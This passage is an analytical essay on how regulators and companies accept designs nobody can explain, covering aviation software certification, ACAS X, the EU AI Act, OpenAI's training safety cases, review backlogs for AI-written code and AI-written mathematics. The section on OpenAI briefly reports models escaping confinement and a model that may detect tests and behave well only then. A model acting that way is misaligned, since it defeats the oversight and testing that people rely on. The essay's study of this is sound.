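Aircraft manufacturers usually follow DO-178C, a 2011 standard from the US organization RTCA, to show regulators that their software is acceptable. Its levels range from A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for software whose failure would not affect safety. Level A software has to meet 71 objectives, compared with 26 for Level D.

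For the more critical levels, engineers write high-level requirements, refine them into low-level ones, and then write the code. They must be able to trace every requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, and every piece of code back to a requirement.

Engineers write the tests from the requirements and then measure which parts of the code those tests exercised. At Level A they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the result by itself. Take an alarm that sounds when an aircraft is low and its wheels are up:

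| Low? | Wheels up? | Alarm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | Yes | Sounds |
| No | Yes | Silent |
| Yes | No | Silent |

Comparing the first two rows shows that altitude matters, and comparing the first and last shows that the wheels do.

If some code never ran during the tests, the engineers have to find out why. DO-178C gives four possible reasons, each with its own remedy:

- The tests were incomplete, so the engineers add more.
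- The code does something necessary that nobody wrote down. The engineers correct the requirements and test the code against them.
- No requirement accounts for the code. This is extraneous code, which includes dead code, left by a mistake, that can never run. The engineers remove it and work out whether they need to repeat any tests.
- The code is there on purpose but switched off, perhaps because it serves another model of aircraft. The engineers show that it cannot run by accident, and test it in any configuration that uses it.

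A machine-found program could meet this standard after people cleaned up its code, as they did with Lion. Thompson's tone discriminator could not have passed, because it relied on cells with no connection to the output.

This is close to a legibility-first policy for the code's mechanism, but it doesn't guarantee that the requirements are right. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after software repeatedly pushed their noses down in response to a faulty sensor. The software worked as specified, but Boeing had specified that it could act on a single sensor and had wrongly assumed that pilots would react quickly enough when the software misfired.

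### ACAS X

Large aircraft have long carried TCAS II, a system that warns pilots about nearby traffic and tells them to climb or descend if there is a risk of collision. Engineers wrote its rules by hand and kept adding to them until it became hard to change one without causing problems with another. In about 2008, with funding from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory began developing a replacement, ACAS X, whose advice comes from a computed table.

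The researchers wrote a model of how aircraft are likely to move and how pilots respond to instructions. They then set a penalty for each kind of outcome, very large for a near-collision and small for an alert or an instruction that reverses an earlier one. A program worked backwards from the moment when the two aircraft would be closest. It calculated the expected penalty of every possible instruction for each combination of altitude difference, climb rates, time remaining and current advice. The onboard computer looks up these penalties about once a second.

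For example, suppose a near-collision carries a penalty of 10,000 and an alert carries a penalty of 10. If the chance of a near-collision is 0.2% without an alert and 0.05% after an instruction to climb, the expected penalty is 20 without the alert and 5 + 10 = 15 with it, so the system tells the pilot to climb. If the chance without an alert were 0.12%, the expected penalty without one would be only 12, and the system would not issue an alert.

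Engineers can therefore explain any entry by repeating the calculation. They usually can't give a short reason why the system starts to alert at one altitude difference and not at a slightly larger one, because the answer depends on all the possible futures in the model. They mapped the advice across many situations to look for anything odd, and adjusted the model's penalties when they disliked what they saw.

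They also tested the tables by simulating huge numbers of encounters, generated from radar records, and comparing the results with TCAS II, and by flying test aircraft. Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and colleagues, in *Formal Verification of ACAS X* (2015), used a theorem prover to work out when each instruction is guaranteed to keep two aircraft apart, given assumptions about how they move and how the pilot responds. They compared the result with a version of the table then in development and found situations where the table's advice conflicted with the theorem. In the same year, Ritchie Lee and colleagues, in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*, used tree search to look for the most likely ways a near-collision could still happen. The same kind of deliberate search for failures exposed KataGo's weakness, but this one took place before the system went into service.

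In 2018 RTCA and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, published a standard for the version for large aircraft, including the algorithm and the tables. The FAA then set terms for approving equipment built to that standard. A manufacturer has to trace its code to the published algorithm and show that its equipment gives the expected output. It doesn't have to justify each number in the tables, because the case for them rests on the model, the costs and the tests done during development.

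Certifiers accepted a machine-found design whose individual choices nobody had written as rules. They could do so partly because the problem is small, with about five main variables, and the table doesn't change in service. They also had decades of radar records to compare with the model. But if the model's assumptions about pilot behavior are wrong, the error could affect the whole table.

### Europe's proposals for machine learning in aircraft

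A neural network is harder to fit into this system, because there may be no explicit model of the problem behind its weights. In a paper for Asia-Pacific regulators, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) said that engineers may be unable to describe a learned system's behaviour fully by breaking requirements down into smaller ones, as they do for conventional systems. The agency wants other evidence to make up for this. A developer would have to state the system's task and operating limits, show that the training data represent them, test how the system handles new and unusual inputs, and monitor it after deployment.

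EASA also asks for explainability, which it defines as giving people what they need to understand the system's function, limitations, assumptions and outputs. The amount of explanation should suit the situation. A pilot with seconds to react needs to know whether to trust a warning, while an accident investigator may need far more. The agency adds that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, since people may trust a system too much or too little.

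The paper treats tools used on the ground differently. The tool itself may not need approval if people fully and independently verify everything it produces. AlphaDev would probably qualify for this exception, since its developers and reviewers could check the finished C++. A network that gives advice during a flight would not, because nobody has time to verify each answer.

In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act, but they are not yet binding. They cover systems that assist people or work alongside them. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that comments had closed in March, that the agency had not yet published its responses, and that a second proposal would apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

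In June 2026 the agency went further in a draft concept paper, which covers reinforcement learning and systems that can operate with no person present. Comments were due by 12 August (EASA, 2026). A system operating alone would have no pilot to catch its errors, so the evidence gathered before use would have to be stronger.

### Transparency under the EU AI Act

The AI Act applies its strictest general rules to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. The main transparency duty, in Article 13, falls on the provider, the company that develops a system or has it developed. The provider must make the system's operation "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". Deployers are the organisations that use the system.

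The provider also has to supply instructions that cover:

- the system's purpose, and the accuracy and robustness it showed in tests
- known or foreseeable circumstances in which it could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights
- what the deployer needs to know about input data, human oversight, maintenance and logs
- where applicable, any features that help to explain the output, and information for interpreting it.

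The words "where applicable" seem to mean that the provider of an opaque system must describe any explanatory feature the system has, but does not always have to build one. The provider must still make the output interpretable enough for proper use, and courts may have to decide how interpretable that is.

The EU AI Act also requires the provider to prepare technical documentation before selling a system, covering its general logic, main design choices and test results. Under Article 14, the people overseeing the system must be able to understand its capacities and limitations, interpret its output and stop it. When certain high-risk systems contribute to a decision that significantly affects someone, Article 86 gives that person a right to a clear explanation from the deployer of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A bank could meet this duty without knowing what each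 part of its credit model does.

The Act also requires providers to monitor a system's performance after it goes on sale and to report serious incidents, generally within 15 days of learning of them. Overall, the Act's duties resemble drug labeling and surveillance more than DO-178C's line-by-line tracing.

The high-risk duties do not apply yet because an amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed them, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as lifts. For aircraft, the Act works through aviation law instead, which is why EASA is writing its own specifications.

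The Act's high-risk rules probably would not cover the van routine if it only assigned parcels by address, but they probably would if it also allocated work according to how individual drivers behaved, because the Act lists systems that assign tasks this way. The company could then have to tell drivers more about the routine, even though its engineers understood it no better than before.

### Safety documentation before AI training

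Most of these rules apply before a product reaches its users. After the Hugging Face attack in July 2026, OpenAI concluded that it needed evidence earlier than that, because its models had caused the damage before they were released. On 28 September it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A safety case for a nuclear plant, for instance, might include the claim that the reactor will shut down if a pump fails, supported by test results and an analysis of how the backup could fail.

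OpenAI asks for slightly less than a full safety case. It says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run for the most advanced, or "frontier", models. Ideally, this documentation would be as thorough as a safety case, which the company calls "an aspirational north star". OpenAI doubts that AI developers can yet match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to foresee. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not deployment.

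Under the three technical parts of the documentation, developers should train models in ways that don't reward cheating, confine them in secure test environments, and monitor what they do. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the run should stop automatically. The guidelines also tell developers not to let automated graders see the chain of thought, so that models stay monitorable.

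During the review, another member of the team writes a dissenting report on weaknesses in the argument, and the training team has to answer it, 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, then review the case, and any of them can stop the run. If a new security flaw later undermines the argument, a plan to pause every affected run takes effect.

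By 18 November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that a model must pass a safety review before each new stage, and that OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access. OpenAI accepts that these requirements slow its releases. A legibility-first policy would also cause delay, but OpenAI's requirements mostly provide confinement and monitoring, and a reviewer can approve a run without knowing how the model reaches its decisions.

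Explanation comes mainly after something goes wrong. The September guidelines call for researchers to look for the root cause of serious misbehaviour, for example by removing part of the training and checking whether the behaviour still appears. OpenAI would then publish the findings. Because researchers would choose what to explain first based on incidents, the policy can do little about a danger that has not yet caused one.

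### How well the substitutes have worked

| Case | Evidence before use | What can remain unexplained | What the evidence depends on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drugs | Controlled trials and a tested dose | Why the drug works | An unchanged product, and harms that people notice |
| DO-178C software | Traced code and requirement-based tests | Little about the code | Correct requirements |
| ACAS X | A published model, simulations and a fixed table | Why each boundary lies where it does | A realistic model of aircraft and pilots |
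| High-risk AI in the EU | Documentation, tests and human oversight | Much of the mechanism | Duties that have not yet applied |
| OpenAI's training runs | Confinement, monitoring and internal review | How the model reaches its decisions | Secure barriers and monitors that detect misbehaviour |

Medicine has the longest record of using designs that nobody can explain, and relying on trials has clearly been safer than trusting plausible theories. Aviation's record is harder to interpret because manufacturers combine traced code with pilot training, backup equipment and accident investigations. ACAS X is the closest precedent for a machine-found design, but it uses a small, fixed table with a published objective. Its acceptance by certifiers therefore gives much less support for accepting a large network that developers keep updating.

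OpenAI's substitutes have the weakest record so far. The July attack happened because confinement failed, and Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor in the company's tests. The new controls may work better, but OpenAI has used them for only a few months and is the main judge of whether they are enough.

Unlike modafinil, a frontier model may detect that it is being tested and change its behaviour. OpenAI's guidelines call for developers to track this and to set limits beyond which training may not continue. If a model behaves well only during tests, more tests of the same kind won't reveal it. Reviewers would then need to know something about how the model makes its decisions before they could trust the test results.

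## When new designs arrive faster than explanations

Trials, certification and safety reviews examine one design at a time, as did the van calculation. It assumed that *T*, the time until someone explains the routine, depends only on the routine, but *T* also depends on how busy the explainers are. A design that would take a month to explain can wait for years if hundreds of others are ahead of it.

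### A model of the explanation backlog

Suppose that machines find 10 new designs a month in some field, that this number doubles every year, and that people can explain 20 a month. For the first year people keep up easily. After 12 months designs arrive as fast as people can explain them, and from then on the backlog grows. At month *t* it is

(120/ln 2) × (2<sup>*t*/12</sup> − 2) − 20 × (*t* − 12).

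The first part is the number of designs that have arrived since month 12, and the second is the number that people have explained in that time. By month 36, 1,039 designs have arrived and people have explained 480, which leaves about 560 unexplained.

| Month | New designs a month | Backlog | Months of work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 24 | 40 | 110 | 5 |
| 36 | 80 | 560 | 28 |
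| 48 | 160 | 1,700 | 85 |

If people explain designs in order of arrival, the last column also shows how long a new design waits for its explanation. In the van calculation, explaining later was cheaper than using the legible substitute only if the explanation came within 30 months. A routine that arrives in month 36 waits 28 months, and one that arrives in month 37 waits 31. Explaining later could therefore be the cheaper choice for the first routine but not for the second, even if the routines and their costs were identical.

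Hiring enough people to explain 40 designs a month would only delay the point when new designs outpace explanations from 12 months to 24. Each further year of delay would require doubling the staff again.

Under the model's assumptions, every design needs its own explanation, all explanations take the same effort, people never get faster at producing them, and designs stay in use forever.

### Designs that people replace before explaining them

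A company might retrain its van routine every three months, and each version might need a new explanation. Let *T* be the average time people need to explain a design, and *L* the average time it stays in service. Assume that both times are exponential, which means that the chance of an explanation or a replacement in the coming month is the same however long the design has been in use. Explanations then come at a rate of 1/*T* and replacements at a rate of 1/*L*, so the share of designs that people explain before replacing them is

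(1/*T*) / (1/*T* + 1/*L*) = *L*/(*L* + *T*).

If *T* is 14 months, people explain 72% of designs that last 36 months on average, but only 18% of those that last three months. If every new version starts out opaque, the formula also gives the share of time the company understands the routine it is running. With a new version every three months, the company understands its routine for about two months a year.

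This estimate is probably too optimistic for short-lived designs. It assumes that explanation times are exponentially distributed, which means people explain some designs very early even though the average is 14 months. More than half of the 18% are explained within two months of entering service. If every explanation took exactly 14 months, the share would be *e*<sup>−*T*/*L*</sup>, which is 68% for the long-lived designs and 1% for the short-lived ones. The formula also assumes that someone starts work on each design the day it enters service, which can't happen when there is a backlog.

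In other ways the formula is too pessimistic. It gives an explanation no value once the design is replaced, but a new version often keeps much of the old one. When a libc++ maintainer reorganised the file containing AlphaDev's routines, the comment on the swap move still applied. A company may also keep a design longer because its engineers understand it.

Replacement can also shrink the backlog without anyone explaining designs faster. If unexplained designs in the first model lasted three months on average before being replaced, the backlog at month 36 would be about 145 instead of 560, but people would still be explaining only 20 designs a month while 80 arrived.

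### Designs that depend on one another

A larger staff would not help if a design has no short explanation, as may be true of the four colour theorem. Staff could also fail to catch up because designs depend on one another.

Machines and people often build new designs on ones that nobody has explained. Suppose the company's search program makes ten versions of the van routine, each by modifying the last, and an engineer who understands one version needs a month to understand the next. Engineers who have kept up can explain the tenth version in a month, but they need ten months if they have explained none of them. *Comprehension Debt in GenAI-Assisted Software Engineering Projects* (2026) describes this problem on a small scale in student projects. In one sprint, a short period of planned work, students accepted AI-written code that they didn't understand, and they got stuck in a later sprint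 when they had to change it.

Components that are easy to explain alone can also cause trouble together. Zittrain retells a case from 2011, when the biologist Michael Eisen found a used book about flies on sale at Amazon for more than $1.7 million. One seller always set its price at 0.9983 times a rival's, and the rival set its own at 1.27059 times the first seller's. Each rule makes sense by itself, and the problem appears only when the two numbers are multiplied, which shows that the price rose about 27% each round. At that rate, a $35 book would pass $1.7 million after 46 rounds.

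Zittrain argues that as unexplained drugs multiply, the number of tests needed to find harmful interactions must grow exponentially. He is right if people need to test combinations of every size, because *n* designs have 2<sup>*n*</sup> combinations. If people need to test only pairs, the number of tests grows quadratically, because *n* designs have *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs.

| Designs | Pairs | All combinations |
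| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 45 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 190 | About 1 million |
| 100 | 4,950 | About 10<sup>30</sup> |
| 560 | 156,520 | More than 10<sup>168</sup> |

Zittrain's claim is correct for all possible combinations, but nobody takes 100 drugs at once. If patients take at most five, 100 drugs give about 75 million combinations of five, which is far too many to test. But that number grows as the fifth power of the number of drugs, which is much slower than exponential growth. For pairs, doubling the number of designs only quadruples the number of tests. However, if the number of designs doubles every year, the number of pairs quadruples every year, which is exponential growth over time. This supports Zittrain's worry, even though his arithmetic counts combinations that nobody would take.

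Engineers reduce the number of possible interactions by limiting which components can affect each other. If each of 560 components exchanges data with only five others, there are 1,400 connections to check instead of 156,520 pairs. *Intellectual Debt in the Agent Era*, a lecture from ML@CL, a machine-learning group at the University of Cambridge, warns, however, that when a company splits a large system into parts and gives each to a separate team, nobody may understand the whole. The lecture's example is Horizon, the British Post Office's accounting system, which neither the Post Office nor its supplier Fujitsu could control.

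The lecturer partly disagrees with Zittrain about where the debt comes from. He thinks companies can usually manage a single opaque model by monitoring it, testing it on altered inputs and retraining it. On this view, counting unexplained models would miss the main problem, because a company could explain every component and still be unable to explain why the whole system made a decision.

### AI-written code

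The growth rates in the model are invented. The best real figures come from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026). It studies a software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The study measures output in pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that a colleague normally reviews. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

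The average active developer went from 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026. Because more people were also contributing, the company's total grew 3.1 times, while the number of reviewers grew 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a person wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. For every 100 pull requests at the start, these figures imply roughly the following:

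| Pull requests | Start | April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A person reviewed and commented | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

The number of pull requests with a written comment from a person rose by about two-thirds, but the number that no person reviewed rose ninefold. Human reviewing capacity therefore grew, which the model doesn't allow for, but output grew faster and exceeded it in little more than a year. AI reviewers filled much of the gap and by the end covered about 84% of pull requests.

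The study measures production and review, which don't show how well anyone understands a change. A reviewer can comment on a change without fully understanding it, or understand it and approve it without comment, and the developer who asked the AI for it may know it well. He and colleagues found no rise in the share of changes that developers later reversed, so there was no sudden drop in quality. They warn that this measure misses many defects and reveals little about how easy the code will be to maintain. They also chose an unusually favourable case, a company that put no limit on spending for AI tools.

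Reviewing takes time from the people who know a program best. Xu, Medappa and colleagues (2025) found in *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* that after the AI assistant GitHub Copilot arrived, experienced core developers reviewed 6.5% more code and wrote 19% less of their own. If they came to understand the program by writing code, writing less could eventually make them worse reviewers, though the study doesn't test this.

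Code in public AI projects has also been getting less human review per line. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) analysed code from 224 organisations. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the median regular contributor's code output grew by 183%. Over the same period, review comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of their earlier level for changes that showed signs of AI use, and to 46% for the rest. If that contributor is typical, reviewers wrote only slightly more comments in total, spread over nearly three times as much code. This is close to the model's assumption of fixed capacity.

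AI companies mostly publish figures on production. Anthropic said in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude had written more than 80% of the code it merged in May, and Bodkin and colleagues note that OpenAI and Google report shares of at least 75%. If people at Anthropic still wrote as much code as before, an 80% share would mean five times as much code, but the share doesn't measure the amount of code or how much of it anyone understands. Anthropic also reported that by August 2026 Claude led 26% of its research and development work. Under the company's definition, a person supervises and approves such work, but they can do so without understanding it. One Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". Bodkin and colleagues found no leading AI company that publishes a measure of its staff's understanding.

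The fastest documented case is Bun, a toolkit for running and building JavaScript programs. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, moved it from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) discloses that he works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and that he used an unreleased version of Claude for much of the work. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, four groups of 16 Claude agents rewrote 535,496 lines in about two days. Two AI reviews checked each change for faults before it went in. The resulting code didn't compile, and Claude then fixed about 1,600 errors in about 12 hours.

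Reading that much code at 200 lines an hour, eight hours a day, would take about 335 working days. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, nevertheless began using the Rust version on 17 June, and Sumner said that "barely anyone noticed". The software developer Simon Willison (2026) looked for evidence of the switch in his own copy of Claude Code and found the names of 563 Rust files.

The Bun figures measure production, automated review and about a month of apparently trouble-free use. They don't show that people understand the new code. But a port is easier to understand than a new design, because Sumner and his colleagues already knew what the old program did and why. If the Rust version keeps the old structure, much of that knowledge should still apply.

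### How well developers understand the code

A few experiments have tested understanding directly. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) gave 35 students, academics and professional developers three small programming tasks. Each participant wrote one program alone, produced another with a language model, and only read the description of the third. The researchers then planted errors in all three programs and asked participants to find them.

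| Code | Errors found | Estimated time per error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Self-written | 88.5% | 32.5 seconds |
| Written with AI | 80.0% | 41.6 seconds |
| Unseen | 66.9% | 87.2 seconds |

Participants understood the AI-written code less well than their own, but much better than code they had never seen. Working with the AI gave them about three-fifths of the gain in understanding that they got from writing code themselves. With the AI, they finished the programming task in about 14½ minutes on average instead of nearly 25. Checking the AI-written program for errors took only half a minute longer.

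The test conditions favoured the AI, so the trade-off may be worse than it looks. Each task involved a single function, and participants looked for errors soon after finishing it. In a large system, the developer may come back months later, and the error may lie in how two functions work together. Memory also accounted for part of the difference. Participants said they had remembered the original code for 59% of the errors they found in their own programs, against 34% for the AI-written ones. Remembering a line helps a person notice that it has changed, but doesn't require understanding why it is there.

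Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, found a larger gap. They asked 54 computer science students to build a web version of a game similar to noughts and crosses. Half the tools were coding agents that edited the program directly. The others were chatbots that gave only short, generic examples, so chatbot users had to write or adapt the code themselves. Students with agents finished sooner and met more of the requirements, but they scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on questions about their own code. If scores followed a bell curve, nearly four in five chatbot users would have scored above the average agent user.

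The researchers then took the agents away and asked everyone to add features, which comes close to Naur's test. Agent users did slightly better overall, apparently because they started from more complete programs, but among students whose first programs were equally good, agent users did worse. Beginners with agents wrote programs as accurate as the experts' but understood their own programs less well, so a manager who judged only the finished programs could not have told the beginners from the experts.

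Agent users did worse at recalling their code and stating its purpose, but not clearly worse at predicting how a change to code they could see would affect the website. The overall score may therefore overstate the disadvantage for a developer who has the code on screen.

Other small experiments have had conflicting results. Oertel and colleagues cite one in which 52 developers learning an unfamiliar library scored lower on a quiz after using AI, and another with 21 participants in which there was no major difference. None of these studies followed people who had worked on the same large program for years, so nobody knows how the gap changes over time.

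Developers' reports are a weaker guide. In *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026), 89.8% of respondents said they always or often verified AI-written code, but 64.2% named reduced understanding of the code as a problem. One interviewee had used AI to build a project in an unfamiliar technology and could check what the project did, but not its code.

Bodkin and colleagues propose a way to measure understanding inside AI companies. In a comprehension audit, independent auditors choose a piece of work and question the people responsible for it, who have to answer without help from AI. The auditors take a sample, so the number of audits doesn't need to grow with the amount of work. If a quarter of the pieces of work had no one who could explain them, 17 random audits would have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure, because 0.75<sup>17</sup> is less than 0.01.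 If the share were 5%, it would take 90 audits.

The same method could estimate the size of the backlog. If 25 of 100 random audits failed, the true failure rate would probably lie between 17% and 33%. This rough estimate would be much closer than any count of lines or comments to Ginac's measure of debt, the share of a system's behaviour that no maintainer can explain. No leading AI company has tried these audits yet, and staff could pass them without knowing why a trained model behaves as it does.

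### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

Mathematicians faced a backlog on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model. The company sorted them into 372 families, each containing a main result and related arguments. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reported that OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

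Eight months earlier, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) had presented attempts at just 10 research problems and noted that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review. The two sets of problems are too different to give a growth rate. If mathematicians could explain 20 families a month, the October release alone would take them about 19 months.

By late November, about 42% of the main results in OpenAI's papers had a computer-checked version in Lean, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October because of a sign error and revised 14 others, Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reported. The error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two depended on. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes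 722 papers on 372 math problems*, OpenAI said it found the problems in an internal audit, but Infobae credits outside experts. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable but worries about the proofs that have no Lean version.

There is much less evidence about how well mathematicians understand the papers. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), Melissa Lee of Monash University described a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University dismissed some of the texts as AI rubbish, while Hector Pasten noticed that the papers he looked at cited other mathematicians better. These are individual reactions to a few papers, and nobody seems to have counted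 how many of the 372 families a mathematician outside OpenAI can explain.

OpenAI has in effect adopted a policy of releasing mathematics first and explaining it later. It calls the manuscripts raw research data and promises better explanations in future releases. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* says the company released summaries of the model's reasoning for only 10 families and plans to fund workshops on understanding major AI-produced results. The policy does little harm while no one reads the manuscripts, but the danger grows when mathematicians use unverified results in their own proofs, as the three withdrawn papers show on a small scale.

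### Whether explanation can keep up

The model assumes that every design needs an explanation, which is too strict. A script that someone runs once to rename some files needs to work, but nobody has to explain it. Mathematicians already derive results that assume the unproven Riemann Hypothesis, and they can likewise rely on a verified proof before anyone can follow it. In such cases, clearing the backlog of explanations would waste effort.

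One explanation may also cover many designs. The theory of Lion also applies to Muon and several older optimizers. Useful results may also attract people to explain them. The model's disproof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős about equal distances between points was published in May 2026. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* said that further work had already built on it. If the company's account is right, some mathematicians understood the disproof well enough to use it within about three months.

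AI can also help explain designs. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of developers had used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review. This shows that the tools are popular, but not that reviewers understood more. *Code Understanding is a Bottleneck for Coding Agents* (2026) found that coding agents can struggle to understand code, so their explanations need the kinds of tests researchers have devised for other AI-written explanations.

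The model can show how much each of these would help:

| Change to the model | Arrivals overtake explanations | Backlog at month 36 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | Month 12 | 560 |
| Nine in ten designs need no explanation | Month 52 | 0 |
| Each explanation covers ten designs | Month 52 | 0 |
| People's capacity doubles every two years | Month 24 | 120 |
| People's capacity doubles every year | Never | 0 |

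A one-off tenfold improvement in the capacity to explain designs delays the backlog by 40 months, however people achieve it. That delay could matter a great deal in a field where growth soon levels off. If growth continues, a backlog will form unless the capacity to explain designs grows as fast as the number of designs. In the company that He and colleagues studied, substantive human review grew by about two-thirds while output tripled, even though developers had all the AI tools they wanted.

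AI might close that gap for a while by doing most of the explaining and leaving people only a short account to read. If an explanation that used to take a person a 40-hour week to find took only an hour to read, people could get through forty times as many, which in the model delays the backlog by a little over five years. After that, reading time would be the limit, and people could keep up only if each explanation covered more and more designs.
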